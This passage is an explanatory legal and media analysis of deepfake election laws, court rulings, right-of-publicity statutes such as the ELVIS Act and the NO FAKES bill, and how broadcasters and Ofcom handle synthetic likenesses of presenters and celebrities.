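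In California, the plaintiffs' expert argued that Community Notes, the system in which X users add corrections to posts, and X's chatbot Grok were already correcting false posts on a large scale. In Hawaii, the plaintiffs' expert said that crowdsourced fact-checking reduces the spread of misinformation. That expert also said that deepfakes are not a special case, because written lies can be just as convincing and spread just as fast.

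These are good arguments against banning deepfakes for months at a time, but they do not fully address the point about timing. A note that halves later sharing does not help people who saw the clip in its first hour and never looked at it again. The comparison with written lies does not show that corrections work quickly, and it may show only that written lies are a serious problem too.

The states lost on the issue of less restrictive options largely because strict scrutiny put the burden of proof on them. Mendez found that California had not shown that it had explored any such options. Hawaii's legislative record did not show whether lawmakers had considered them. Hawaii's expert agreed that better media literacy would help people spot political deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park, quoting the Supreme Court, replied that the First Amendment does not let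 a state "sacrifice speech for efficiency".

The judge's treatment of the experts may be open to challenge. She decided the case on summary judgment, which is for cases where the important facts are undisputed, and judges are not supposed to weigh evidence at that stage. But she acknowledged "competing evidence" on counterspeech and then found that counterspeech "appears to be a viable" alternative. Her ruling has a firmer basis in the state's failure to prove its case on the other alternatives.

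The states also weakened their argument that candidates lack time to answer a fake by having their laws cover such long periods before an election. A candidate has little time to respond in the last few days of a campaign, but one in Hawaii could have had nine months. California's new 30-day limit fits the argument better, though a correction can still reach many voters in that time.

In Minnesota, Attorney General Keith Ellison submitted declarations from two experts who concluded that free speech could not adequately counter deepfakes. One of them, the communication scholar Jeff Hancock, had used ChatGPT while preparing his declaration, which cited an article that did not exist. The judge threw out the declaration in January 2025 and refused to accept a corrected copy, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). This left the state with one expert witness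 on the question, though the false citation does not prove that Hancock was wrong about deepfakes.

### Minnesota's labelled parodist

Kohls lost in Minnesota because the Eighth Circuit ruled on 9 February 2026 that he faced no credible threat of prosecution. He needed to show such a threat to have standing to challenge the state's law in federal court. Judge Colloton wrote that by labelling his videos as parody, Kohls tells viewers that the statements in them cannot reasonably be taken as fact. The labelled videos are therefore not deepfakes under Minnesota's law.

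Kohls also argued that he posted unlabeled videos, but he had given the district court no evidence of any. He said the law would discourage people from sharing his work and cost him income, but Colloton found that Kohls had not shown that anyone had been deterred or that he had lost money.

Franson, by contrast, had reposted the Harris video without a label. Minnesota's officials argued that she too lacked standing, because no reasonable person would believe the video even unlabelled. Colloton noted that the state's own expert had described deepfakes as so realistic that people often cannot tell whether they are real. He also cited evidence that a sitting governor and senator had considered the video realistic. He concluded that the law arguably covered Franson's repost, so she could sue.

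The evidence about the politicians is weaker than it sounds, because it does not show that an ordinary viewer believed the video. The opinion does not name the politicians, but they were presumably Newsom and Klobuchar. Neither seems to have been fooled, since Newsom complained that someone had manipulated Harris's voice. They were worried that other people would believe the video, which may have been sensible.

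Franson lost because she had waited too long to ask for a preliminary injunction, an emergency order that blocks a law while a case continues. She asked for it more than 16 months after the legislature passed the law, which she had voted for herself. She argued that the delay should be counted from amendments made in 2024, but Colloton replied that these had changed only the timing and penalties. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that they wanted guidance on whether the law was constitutional, but Colloton answered that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" and did not decide the question.

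The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that Minnesota's definition depends only on how realistic a video is, and that the word "parody" was in the title of Kohls's post, not in the video. But the test is what a reasonable person would believe, and people who watch a video on YouTube can usually see its title. Colloton's reading makes sense for those viewers, but less sense for a clip that many people will first see somewhere else.

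The Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the case, leaving Kohls with a favourable interpretation of the law. But Minnesota's courts have the final say on what a Minnesota statute means, and they could read the definition differently if a county attorney prosecuted someone over a labelled parody.

### One label, two legal effects

The California and Minnesota rulings can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of label. AB 2839 would have forced Kohls to use a label with wording and type size set by the state, which the California court found to be an unconstitutional burden. The label that protects him in Minnesota is one he had already chosen and worded himself, and he placed it in the title, where it did not interfere with the video.

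But a label is not entirely voluntary if leaving it off can lead to prosecution. Suppose the Babylon Bee makes a realistic, deadpan video about a candidate for governor of Minnesota and refuses to label it. If a reasonable person would believe the video, the site's staff could face criminal charges. They could avoid the risk by adding the word "parody", but they argued that this would ruin the joke. Under Mendez's reasoning, this pressure would be compelled speech. The Eighth Circuit did not consider the point because it never reached the constitutional question.

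The courts also disagree about whether people believe labelled satire. Hawaii's lawyers argued that viewers could not reasonably mistake self-declared satire for fact, and Park rejected the argument. Ten days later, the Eighth Circuit accepted a very similar one. Procedure explains part of the difference. Park had to accept any arguable reading of the law that put the plaintiffs at risk, while Kohls, who wanted a preliminary injunction, had to show clearly that he was likely to have standing. The evidence also differed. Park had examples of readers who had taken the Babylon Bee's stories for real news, while the judges in the Minnesota case focused on the message a label conveys.

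The rules on standing also lead both sides to make strange arguments. To get into court, satirists have to argue that their jokes might fool people. Government lawyers defend these laws by saying that deepfakes deceive voters, but to contest standing they have to argue that the deepfake in the case would deceive nobody. In Minnesota they argued this even about the unlabelled Harris clip, and a defendant charged over a similar video would surely quote them.

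A label also protects only people who keep it attached. On the Eighth Circuit's reasoning, Kohls could post the labeled Harris clip in Minnesota, but Franson risked prosecution for sharing Musk's unlabeled repost. Removing the state's power to require labels, as Mendez did, protects people who repost satire in good faith, but unless another law applies, it also protects someone who deliberately removes the label from a joke and passes it off as real.

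The constitutional question in Minnesota is still open. The district court can consider new evidence about Kohls's standing, and Franson can still ask for a permanent injunction, where her delay may matter less. In August 2026 the court was holding their case for possible coordination with *X Corp. v. Ellison*, a similar challenge that X filed in 2025, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Standing became an issue in that case too in December 2025. The reasoning against Kohls's standing applies poorly to X, because a platform carries unlabelled reposts, such as Musk's, as well as labelled originals.

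### Montana's political mailers

The most recent ruling concerns printed mailers in which a political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former Montana legislator, used AI-generated images to attack state legislators' voting records. Some images showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, to represent bills they had supported. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. Candidates and their allies complained to the state's election regulator, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which also represents Bartel.

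The campaign's images vary widely in realism. Nobody would believe that a petrol pump dispenses cash, but a voter could think a photograph of a politician holding a flag was real, even if the committee meant it as a comment on a vote.

Bartel and his committee sued over Montana's 2025 law, which restricts certain AI-generated political content during a 60-day period. Like the plaintiffs in Hawaii, they objected to special treatment for the media. Their complaint argued that "Institutional media may traffic in deepfakes; independent political speakers may not," according to the Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

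On the eve of the August 2026 hearing, the regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and announced that the complaints would be dismissed. The institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) called this an important victory. The case continued, and in September Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. She blocked the law on First Amendment grounds, Charles (2026) reported in *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*.

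The regulator's decision came too late to give other satirists much reassurance. A favourable finding helps someone who has already published and can afford a lawyer, but a person deciding whether to post a joke needs to know beforehand that it is legal. Even an exemption that the regulator applies generously may not provide that assurance if satirists have to go through a complaint to benefit from it.

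## When a likeness needs consent, and when parody excuses its absence

Election deepfake laws mainly protect voters from deception, whereas the right of publicity gives people legal control over uses of their name, image, voice or likeness, chiefly commercial ones. A producer who wants to air a synthetic likeness therefore has to check both kinds of law. A label helps much less with the right of publicity, because telling viewers that a singer's voice is a clone doesn't mean she agreed to its use.

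### How the right works

The American right of publicity began with a dispute over a flour advertisement. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared on 25,000 posters for Franklin Mills flour. After a backlash, the state's legislators passed a law in 1903 that banned using a living person's identity for advertising or trade without written consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining right of publicity*). A federal appeals court named the right in 1953, when it held that baseball players could grant exclusive licenses to use their photographs.

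A person who sues typically has to show that the defendant used their identity without consent and for commercial advantage, and that this harmed them. Courts have interpreted "identity" broadly. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Ford and its advertising agency for hiring a backup singer to imitate Bette Midler, and a jury later awarded $400,000. Four years later the same court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board. Her claim did not depend on deception, since nobody could have mistaken the robot for her. Judge Alex Kozinski warned that the right had grown too broad.

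Newer laws on digital replicas generally require a realistic copy, which would exclude the robot. But several cover films, programmes and songs as well as advertisements. Their parody exemptions are important because comedy sketches, which are rarely advertisements, can fall under these laws.

The right comes from state law, so it varies by state. Rijo cites a Congressional Research Service finding that 35 states recognised it as of 2020. It lasts for 20 years after death in Virginia, 70 in California and 100 in Oklahoma. In Tennessee it lasts at least ten years and then ends only if two years pass without commercial use, according to Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act*, so an estate that keeps using the likeness commercially could hold the right indefinitely.

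### New York drops its disclaimer

New York's law on dead performers used to contain a safe harbour for labelled replicas. Heirs could object to a replica only if the public was likely to think they had authorised it. A producer could avoid liability by putting a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits and in any related advertisement that showed the replica.

New York removed the disclaimer option in December 2025. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) makes it unlawful to knowingly use an unauthorised replica in an audiovisual work, a sound recording or a live musical performance, whatever the audience believes. A disclaimer made sense when the wrong was misleading people about permission, but anyone who adds one now is only admitting to the lack of permission that makes the use unlawful.

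Legislators kept an exemption for works "of parody, satire, commentary, or criticism" and did not require them to carry a label. They also exempted documentaries, docudramas and most works in which performers appear as themselves, even if somewhat fictionalised. A producer may therefore put a dead star in a docudrama about her life, but needs her heirs' consent to cast her in a new fictional role, according to *New York State of Mind*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

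The satire exemption weakens the rule on fictional roles. Suppose a studio makes a satirical film about airlines that stars a replica of a dead comic actor. He would have expected a fee for such a role, yet the film is clearly satire. A judge could limit the exemption to works that comment on the actor himself. But the statute lists satire separately from parody, and satire, as the Supreme Court described it in *Campbell*, need not target the person it borrows from.

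If the heirs won, they could recover the greater of their losses or $2,000, plus the studio's profits from the replica and possibly punitive damages. Few estates can sue, however, because the performer must have lived in New York at death and the right expires after 40 years. Ochoa points out in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* that the original law also applied only to people who died on or after 29 May 2021.

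### California and Tennessee

In California, section 3344 of the Civil Code lets living people sue for at least $750 over the knowing use of their likeness in advertising or products. On paper, a 2024 law, AB 1836, gives dead celebrities more protection than living ones against being replicated in films. Anyone who makes or distributes a replica of a dead celebrity in a film, programme or recording without the heirs' consent owes at least $10,000.

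California's AB 1836 exempts a use "for purposes of comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. This exemption depends on why somebody used the replica, while New York's depends on what kind of work the film is. The heirs in the airline example might have a stronger case in California, where they could argue that the studio used the actor's face to sell tickets and that any other actor could have delivered the satire.

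Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects both living and dead people. It applies to anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public without authorisation, "regardless of purpose", according to JD Supra's *The King Is Dead, Long Live the King*. It also covers people who distribute tools for cloning voices and likenesses.

The Act exempts satire and parody only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment" (Counsel Stack, *Tenn. Code Ann. § 47-25-1107*). The First Amendment would protect those uses anyway, so the exemption gives satirists almost nothing extra and leaves the law as broad as the Constitution allows. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk* predicted that the exemption's scope would stay unclear for a long time while courts worked out what the Constitution requires.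 A comedian may therefore have to go to court to find out whether a particular use is exempt.

### Washington's forged digital likeness

Washington State's law, in force since June 2026, is closer to the election statutes because it contains a reasonable-viewer test. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026) defines a "forged digital likeness" as one that is indistinguishable from a genuine recording, misrepresents the person's appearance, speech or conduct, and is likely to deceive a reasonable person. A prominently labelled clip might therefore fall outside the definition, though *Washington Becomes the Latest State to Expand Right of Publicity Protections* (Kalinowski, Bayard and Vallens, 2026) treats that as an open question.

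Lawyers disagree about how far Washington's law reaches. Under the statute, a use infringes the right only if it appears on or in goods, advertises something or raises funds. The use need not be for profit, so a charity's advertisement can infringe, but a political joke outside those uses does not. IP & Media Law Updates' *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law* describes the law more broadly, as a general rule against deceptive impersonation that covers non-commercial speech.

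The exemptions are older than the amendment. They cover satire and parody on matters of public interest, as well as films and television programmes, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Exemptions from use restrictions*. But they refer to a "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness", and legislators did not add "forged digital likeness" to that list. Under a strict reading, a satirist could lose the exemption by using AI.

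Kalinowski and colleagues expect courts to apply the exemptions anyway, because the exemptions refer back to the section that creates the liability and because the law would otherwise raise serious constitutional problems. The definition of "likeness" also supports this reading, since it includes any "clear representation" of a face other than a photograph. The best counterargument is that legislators listed the two terms separately elsewhere in the statute and presumably had a reason, but this looks more like an oversight.

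### The federal NO FAKES bill

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) is a bill that would give everyone, famous or not, a national right over "highly realistic" computer-generated copies of their voice or visual likeness. Living people could license the right but not sell it. Their heirs would hold it for ten years and could then renew it for five years at a time, until 70 years after the death. Each renewal would require recent public use of the likeness, but a recording still on sale would count, so a successful singer's estate could renew easily.

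Anyone who published an unauthorised replica would be liable if they knew what it was or deliberately avoided finding out. Platforms that host users' uploads would generally become liable only after a formal notice or a court order.

The bill excludes genuine news, public affairs and sports broadcasts if the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it. It also excludes documentary, historical and biographical portrayals, unless they create the false impression that the person took part.

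The 2025 version's exclusion for parody was more awkward. According to Bigman's *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*, a replica used for commentary, satire or parody had to be "consistent with the public interest" in "bona fide" uses of those genres. That wording could lead judges to ask whether a joke was worth making, which the Supreme Court declined to do in *Campbell*. The sponsors introduced a revised bill in May 2026 with new safeguards for free speech, according to Rep. Salazar's office in *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee*.

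The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for it in committee. He asked whether it might cover satire like *The Onion*'s or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Another sponsor, Chris Coons, replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

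### Denmark and the United Kingdom

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, announced a similar bill in October 2026 after someone manipulated her social media profile. The bill, which was not yet law, would give citizens automatic rights over their physical likeness and voice, according to World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026). The Danish government's 2025 proposal for such a right would have left parody and satire legal. Even with an exemption like that, courts must decide whether a convincing fake is satire, including fakes of Stampe, whom satirists will want to imitate.

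The United Kingdom has no general right of this kind. Performers there can sue over a false commercial endorsement only if it misleads customers. On 30 November 2026 the actors' union Equity published an open letter asking for "personality rights" over voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. About 5,000 members signed it, including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026).

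The rights requested in the letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, would protect every "performer, politician or member of the public" from "malicious" replicas. Much political satire is malicious in the ordinary sense of the word. A British law that used this test without a parody exemption would have the same fault as the "outrageousness" standard that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Hustler*. The rights would also cover mannerisms, which goes further than most replica laws and could affect impressionists who never use a computer.

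### How strong the right should be

The argument for a strong right starts from the idea that people should control their own voice and likeness, whether they are, in Coons's words, "Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington". A law limited to commercial harm would do little for an ordinary teenager, who has no endorsement deals to lose. Washington's law addresses this by allowing damages for non-economic harm, such as humiliation, even when the infringer made no profit.

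Performers also want to be paid. In 1977, in its only case on the right of publicity, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the First Amendment did not protect a television station that had broadcast Hugo Zacchini's entire 15-second human cannonball act. Viewers who have seen the whole act at home have less reason to buy a ticket. Similarly, a studio that owns a convincing replica of an actor has less reason to hire the actor.

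Opponents worry that powerful people will use the same right to suppress criticism. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues in *The No Fakes Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, and News* that the federal bill would give anyone who dislikes a clip a "heckler's veto". A platform that wrongly decided a clip was satire could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work, so removing the clip would be the safe choice, as with California's AB 2655.

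Supporters answer that the exclusions already protect satire, and Blackburn told the Senate that the bill was no threat to free speech. They can point out that satirists don't need a clone, since impressionists and cartoonists have managed without one. Opponents reply that a clone lets people who can't do impressions make satire, and that an exclusion does little for someone whose clip a platform has already removed.

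EFF has the better argument about platforms, but Congress could fix the problem by protecting platforms that reasonably and in good faith judge a clip to be satire. This would not weaken performers' rights. The argument about lost pay is strong when a replica replaces a performer in a role, but weak for politicians, who are not usually paid when they are satirized.

### What valid consent covers

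Washington accepts "written or oral, express or implied" consent, so a presenter who helps to test her AI double may have agreed to more than she realises. New York requires written consent for commercial uses of living people's likenesses. Under the federal bill, a licence from a living adult would have to be in writing, carry her signature and describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. Licences under a union agreement that covers replicas would follow that agreement instead.

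**Scope.** Advertising licences usually specify the media, territory, product category and duration, and a licence for a double needs at least as much detail. A licence for "comic use in one episode" doesn't settle whether the producer may use the double in a trailer or post the sketch online. California's AB 2602 voids some vague clauses that let a replica replace work a performer would otherwise do in person. Lawyers disagree about whether a valid clause needs both a specific description and a lawyer or union acting for the performer. The law firm Perkins Coie says the statute's plain language does not appear to require both. A producer would still be wise to have both.

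The federal bill would cap likeness licences at ten years for living adults. A licence for a child's likeness would last at most five years, end when the child turns 18 and need a court's approval.

Under the bill, a licence can be valid even if the presenter has not approved the script. A description of the intended uses might list a comedy sketch without including the double's lines. A presenter who cares about the words has to negotiate a right to approve them, preferably in the final edit, because editing can change the meaning of a line she accepted on paper.

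**Reuse.** Under the bill, a programme made with permission could still be used after the licence expired, within the original terms. For example, the producer could repeat an old sketch if the licence allowed repeats, but could not make a new one. A 2025 agreement between American advertisers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA requires 48 hours' notice and written consent for replicas in advertisements. If the replica replaces in-person work, the performer earns 1.5 times the standard session fee.

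Whether a performer can withdraw consent to the use of their likeness depends mostly on the contract. Producers will resist a right to withdraw that could make a finished programme unusable, and performers may reasonably fear being tied to a joke they have come to regret. A fair compromise would let performers withdraw freely until production starts and refuse any new use after that.

### A comic double in a political message

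Suppose an American television presenter licenses a realistic AI double for one comedy programme. In one sketch, the double endorses all four candidates for governor, each more lavishly than the last. A supporter of one candidate cuts the sketch down to a single endorsement and posts it online as genuine.

The presenter probably has no claim against the producer, who kept to the licence. The presenter could sue for breach of contract if the producer had supplied the clip for the political message. Her claim against the supporter depends on which law applies.

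| Law | Can the presenter sue the supporter? |
|---|---|
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Doubtful, because asking for votes is not clearly advertising or trade. The 2025 amendment protects only the dead |
| California, section 3344 | Doubtful, because the clip does not sell a product |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Probably, unless a court decides that the First Amendment protects the clip |
| Washington, personality rights law | Probably not, unless the clip also asks for donations or advertises something |
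| NO FAKES bill, if Congress passes it | Probably, because he knowingly published a realistic replica without permission |

The parody exemptions should not help the supporter much. The original sketch was satire, but he removed the joke when he cut the other three endorsements. Under California's and Tennessee's wording, he would have to show that his own use was satirical. New York's wording refers to the work, but his edited clip is arguably a new work that isn't humorous.

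Washington's law is harder to apply if he also asks for donations. One exemption covers political campaigns unless they falsely claim a person's endorsement, as he has. Another covers uses connected with political matters in general, without that limit. If the general exemption protected him, the rule about false endorsements would have almost no effect, so a court should probably apply the specific rule. Washington's separate law on forged likenesses, SHB 1205, also has an exception for political matters, according to American Legal Blogger.

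Other areas of law fill only some of the gaps. California's section 20010 does not help the presenter, because she is not a candidate. A defamation claim could also fail, since a false endorsement of a respectable candidate may not harm her reputation. The other three candidates have no claim under the publicity laws, since the likeness is not theirs. People who shared the clip believing it was real would not be liable under the federal bill if they took it down as soon as feasible after learning it was not.

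The producer may have the simplest claim. If it owns the copyright in the sketch, it can object to the copying whether or not the clip is an advertisement. The supporter could plead fair use, but under *Campbell* that defence is stronger for people who mock the work they copy, and he was not mocking the sketch. The presenter cannot enforce a copyright she does not own, so her licence should require the producer to act promptly if anyone misuses the double.

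## Putting a synthetic likeness on air

A signed licence settles what a producer may do with a presenter's double, but it doesn't ensure that viewers understand what they are watching. The producer must still decide what the double is for, how real it should look, when to tell the audience, when to schedule the programme and how to control the clips afterwards. Broadcasters have handled these decisions very differently, and regulators have issued few rulings to guide them.

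### What the likeness is for

On Christmas Day 2020 Channel 4, a British public broadcaster, showed a deepfake of Queen Elizabeth II giving an alternative Christmas message. The fake Queen joked about "Netflix and Phil" with the Duke of Edinburgh and performed a TikTok dance. The Independent reported that Ian Katz, the channel's director of programmes, called the film a "powerful reminder" of misinformation.

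The commercial broadcaster ITV used deepfakes mainly for comedy. Its six-part series *Deep Fake Neighbour Wars*, released in January 2023, put celebrities' faces on actors in a spoof documentary about feuding neighbours. According to Byam Shaw (2023), deepfaked versions of Idris Elba and Kim Kardashian argue over a shared garden in south London, while a deepfaked Greta Thunberg complains to the council about her neighbours' Christmas decorations.

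During the 2024 Paris Olympics, the American network NBC used an AI copy of the sports commentator Al Michaels's voice to narrate daily recaps on its streaming service, Peacock. Subscribers could get recaps tailored to their interests, with millions of possible versions, more than any presenter could record in person.

In October 2025 Channel 4 broadcast an edition of *Dispatches*, its current affairs series, about AI and jobs. The presenter, who had seemed to report from several locations, turned out at the end to be AI-generated. Channel 4 called this a "deliberate on-screen stunt" to show how convincing AI had become. The presenter was an invented person and so not a synthetic likeness in the strict sense, but Channel 4 still had to decide when to tell viewers.

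The purpose of a synthetic likeness affects how a British producer can defend a programme. According to Antoniou (2023), in *Ofcom guidance to broadcasters on synthetic media*, context and the public interest can sometimes justify departing from the Broadcasting Code, which is enforced by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Channel 4 could argue that a warning about deepfakes has to include a convincing one. That argument would not help a producer who used a deepfake only to save a presenter a day in the studio.

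| Programme | Did the person agree? | How viewers were told | Complaints and rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 4's deepfake Queen, 2020 | Nothing suggests she did | Advance publicity and absurd jokes | 347 complaints by 4 January 2021; no known breach |
| ITV's *Deep Fake Neighbour Wars*, 2023 | No | Opening disclaimer, permanent caption and unmasking at the end | No known ruling |
| NBC's Al Michaels recaps, 2024 | Yes | NBC advertised the voice as AI | No known ruling |
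| Channel 4's AI presenter, 2025 | She was invented | Announcement at the end | No known ruling |

The 347 complaints come from Ofcom's *Weekly Broadcast Report*, which lists only programmes with at least 50 complaints. No other programme reached 50 in the two weeks it covers. But the total is poor evidence that the film fooled people, because someone who complained that it was disrespectful to the Queen probably knew it was fake.

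### Asking the person, or not

ITV's producers made the series without the celebrities' consent. It used 35 lookalikes, and its opening disclaimer told viewers that the "real celebs have had nothing to do with this", according to informitv. Ron Moscona, a lawyer whom Byam Shaw quotes, thought the show tested the limits of the law. He said the show had to make "abundantly clear" both that the images were fake and that the celebrities had not approved them.

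The trailer showed one of those celebrities, Olivia Colman, cuddling Jay-Z on a sofa. She later signed Equity's open letter against "malicious" replicas, according to The A.V. Club. Her signature doesn't show she objected to the sketch, but a producer who plans to use someone's face without asking can expect less goodwill now than in 2023.

British law gives people no general right over their likeness, but the Broadcasting Code gives some protection to a person whose synthetic likeness is broadcast. Anyone a programme treats unfairly can complain to Ofcom, whether or not they took part in it. Ofcom can order the broadcaster to air a summary of its decision, but it can't award damages.

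The most relevant British case of 2026 is Ofcom's fairness and privacy investigation, opened in October, into Channel 5's *Power: The Downfall of Huw Edwards*. The drama uses no AI; the actor Martin Clunes plays the former BBC newsreader. Channel 5 said it would "robustly" defend the programme (Craig, 2026, *Ofcom launches investigation into Channel 5's Huw Edwards drama starring Martin Clunes*). The fairness rules cover how a programme portrays someone, whatever technique it uses, so the decision could also guide producers who want to use a computer-generated face in a drama.

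Broadcasters can also clone their own staff, and a radio station that has recorded a presenter every morning for ten years has all the material it needs. In *Attorney Says Radio Contracts Have An AI Clone Problem* (Coats, 2026), an entertainment lawyer says that American radio contracts rarely protect presenters against this. Broadcasters also want protection from clones made by others. *Broadcasters Back NO FAKES Act* (Winslow, 2026) reports that 50 state broadcasters' associations wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 to support the NO FAKES bill. The two positions are compatible because the bill would let a station use a clone that its presenter had licensed.

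### How real it looks and when viewers find out

A cruder likeness is less likely to deceive anyone but may also be less funny. Reviewers disagreed about how convincing ITV's fakes were. informitv found them "remarkably plausible", while Byam Shaw thought they worked best when the characters faced the camera and found some of the voices rough. A producer can't rely on visible flaws to warn the audience, since some viewers won't notice them.

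The comedy doesn't always give enough warning either. A scholar argued in The Conversation that deepfakes are not an ethical problem in obvious comedy, because the audience laughs knowing that the scene isn't real. People who chose to watch *Deep Fake Neighbour Wars* probably do know that, but someone who walks in during a quiet scene may not. Moscona warned that better technology increases the risk of misunderstanding.

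Staging can make it clear that a likeness is synthetic without a label. On *America's Got Talent*, the singer Daniel Emmet stood in front of a camera while the screen above him showed Simon Cowell singing in his place. The real Cowell was watching from the judges' panel. Viewers could see the singer, the fake and the original at once, so they could see how the trick was done.

Most programmes can't have the real person present alongside the likeness, so they need some kind of notice. ITV used three. The series opened with a disclaimer beginning "This is all fake", kept a "Deep Fake" caption on screen throughout, and ended each episode with the actors shaking off their digital masks. The disclaimer reached everyone who watched from the start, and the caption also reached people who joined later.

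Channel 4's AI presenter identified herself as AI only in the closing moments of *Dispatches*, so anyone who switched off ten minutes early would have missed the disclosure. "Because I'm not real," she said, and added that she had not been on location, according to Advanced Television's *Channel 4’s Dispatches deploys AI presenter* (2025).

Channel 4 said the film complied with its guidelines on AI, which include a commitment to tell audiences when it uses the technology. According to Drop Media's *Channel 4 Dispatches claims first with use of AI presenter*, the channel argued that the ending made sure viewers understood the stunt's purpose. That defence is fair for people who watched the ending. An announcement at the start would have ruined the experiment, but the channel could have told viewers that something in the programme was not what it seemed and left them to work out what.

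A voice clone is harder to label because a listener may never look at the screen. NBC publicised the Michaels recaps as AI-generated, but some listeners won't have seen the publicity. The obvious solution is a spoken notice at the start of each recap. It would take a few seconds and, unlike a label on a joke, wouldn't spoil anything.

### What Ofcom requires

Ofcom has no special rule for deepfakes. In an April 2023 note to broadcasters, *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming*, it said it was confident that the existing Code would protect audiences, and it pointed to four parts of the Code.

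Section Two covers harm and offence, and includes a rule that factual programmes must not materially mislead the audience. That rule applied to *Dispatches* but would largely not have applied to ITV's comedy. Section Two also requires producers who simulate news in a drama or documentary to leave no reasonable possibility that viewers will mistake it for real news, which is the first rule for a satirist to check before cloning a newsreader.

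Section Five requires news to be accurate. Sections Seven and Eight protect people from unfair treatment and unwarranted invasions of privacy. The note gave the example of a deepfake of a real person that viewers mistake for genuine footage, in a way that is unfair to that person. A disclaimer may prevent the mistake, but the note did not state that one would always be enough.

Ofcom's approach gives producers more freedom than the American election laws do. It prescribes no wording or type size, and it considers comedy as part of a programme's context, so it needs no parody exemption. But it also leaves producers uncertain, because the note cited no ruling on a deepfake that would show how late a reveal can come or whether a caption in the corner is enough.

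Later guidance has added little outside elections. Ofcom's list of notes to broadcasters, which runs to late May 2026, shows no later note devoted to synthetic media. In its June AI strategy, Ofcom (2026) repeated that it regulates outcomes rather than particular technologies, and that companies may use AI without asking for its approval. It had also interviewed studios and AI production companies, and said this research might eventually lead to standards. It added that compliance is particularly difficult in live programmes. An editor can check every line a double speaks in a recorded show before broadcast, but a live double may need a delay and somebody ready to cut the sound.

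The celebrities also could not use the Code's fairness rules against *Deep Fake Neighbour Wars*, because it was available only on ITVX, ITV's streaming service. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that Ofcom has not historically regulated streaming services in the same way as traditional broadcasters. If ITV had shown the same episodes on its main channel, the celebrities could have used the rules.

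The Media Act 2024 is meant to close this gap. It will bring the most-watched on-demand services, and those that public broadcasters use to meet their public service duties, under rules much closer to those for television. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) invited comments on a draft code until 7 August. The draft includes rules on fairness and privacy, so people portrayed in a future ITVX series of this kind could complain about it.

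### Choosing the date

Channel 4 showed its deepfake of the Queen at the same time as the BBC showed her real Christmas message. The timing improved the joke, and viewers had reason to expect something unusual, since the channel had broadcast alternative Christmas messages for years. But someone flicking between channels could see two Queens within a few seconds and have to work out which was real.

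Limits are stricter during elections. Before the May 2024 local elections, Ofcom used *Election programming* to remind stations of the earlier note and warn that it would act quickly on misleading synthetic footage. It would treat any breach as potentially serious and consider a statutory sanction. The election period for the London mayoral vote began 44 days before polling day, about half the usual American window of 90 days.

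Candidates may not present any kind of programme during the election period. Ofcom says the rule is meant to prevent them from gaining an unfair advantage by appearing on air. Suppose a channel has licensed a synthetic double of a television chef who then runs for mayor. The channel might argue that the rule covers only candidates acting as presenters, and that the double isn't the candidate. The argument is weak, because viewers would see the same face every evening and the advantage would be much the same.

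Repeats need the same attention as first broadcasts. A sketch about a politician may be harmless in January, but an automated schedule may repeat it in the week of the vote. A producer can prevent this by recording which programmes contain synthetic likenesses of politicians and having someone check that list whenever an election period begins.

### Keeping control of the clips

Most broadcasters now post extracts online, and viewers make their own. ITV's permanent caption seems designed for such clips, as both Byam Shaw and informitv noted. Unlike an opening disclaimer, it stays on a clip cut from the middle of an episode. A clip from *Dispatches* can just as easily omit the reveal, and it then shows an ordinary-looking reporter doing her job.

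A broadcaster can test a disclosure by picking the ten seconds that would embarrass the person most and watching them on a phone without sound. If nothing in the picture identifies the clip as fake, the disclosure depends on people seeing the rest of the programme. Anyone can crop out a caption at the edge of the picture. Placing it across the person's chest makes cropping harder, but makes the programme uglier.

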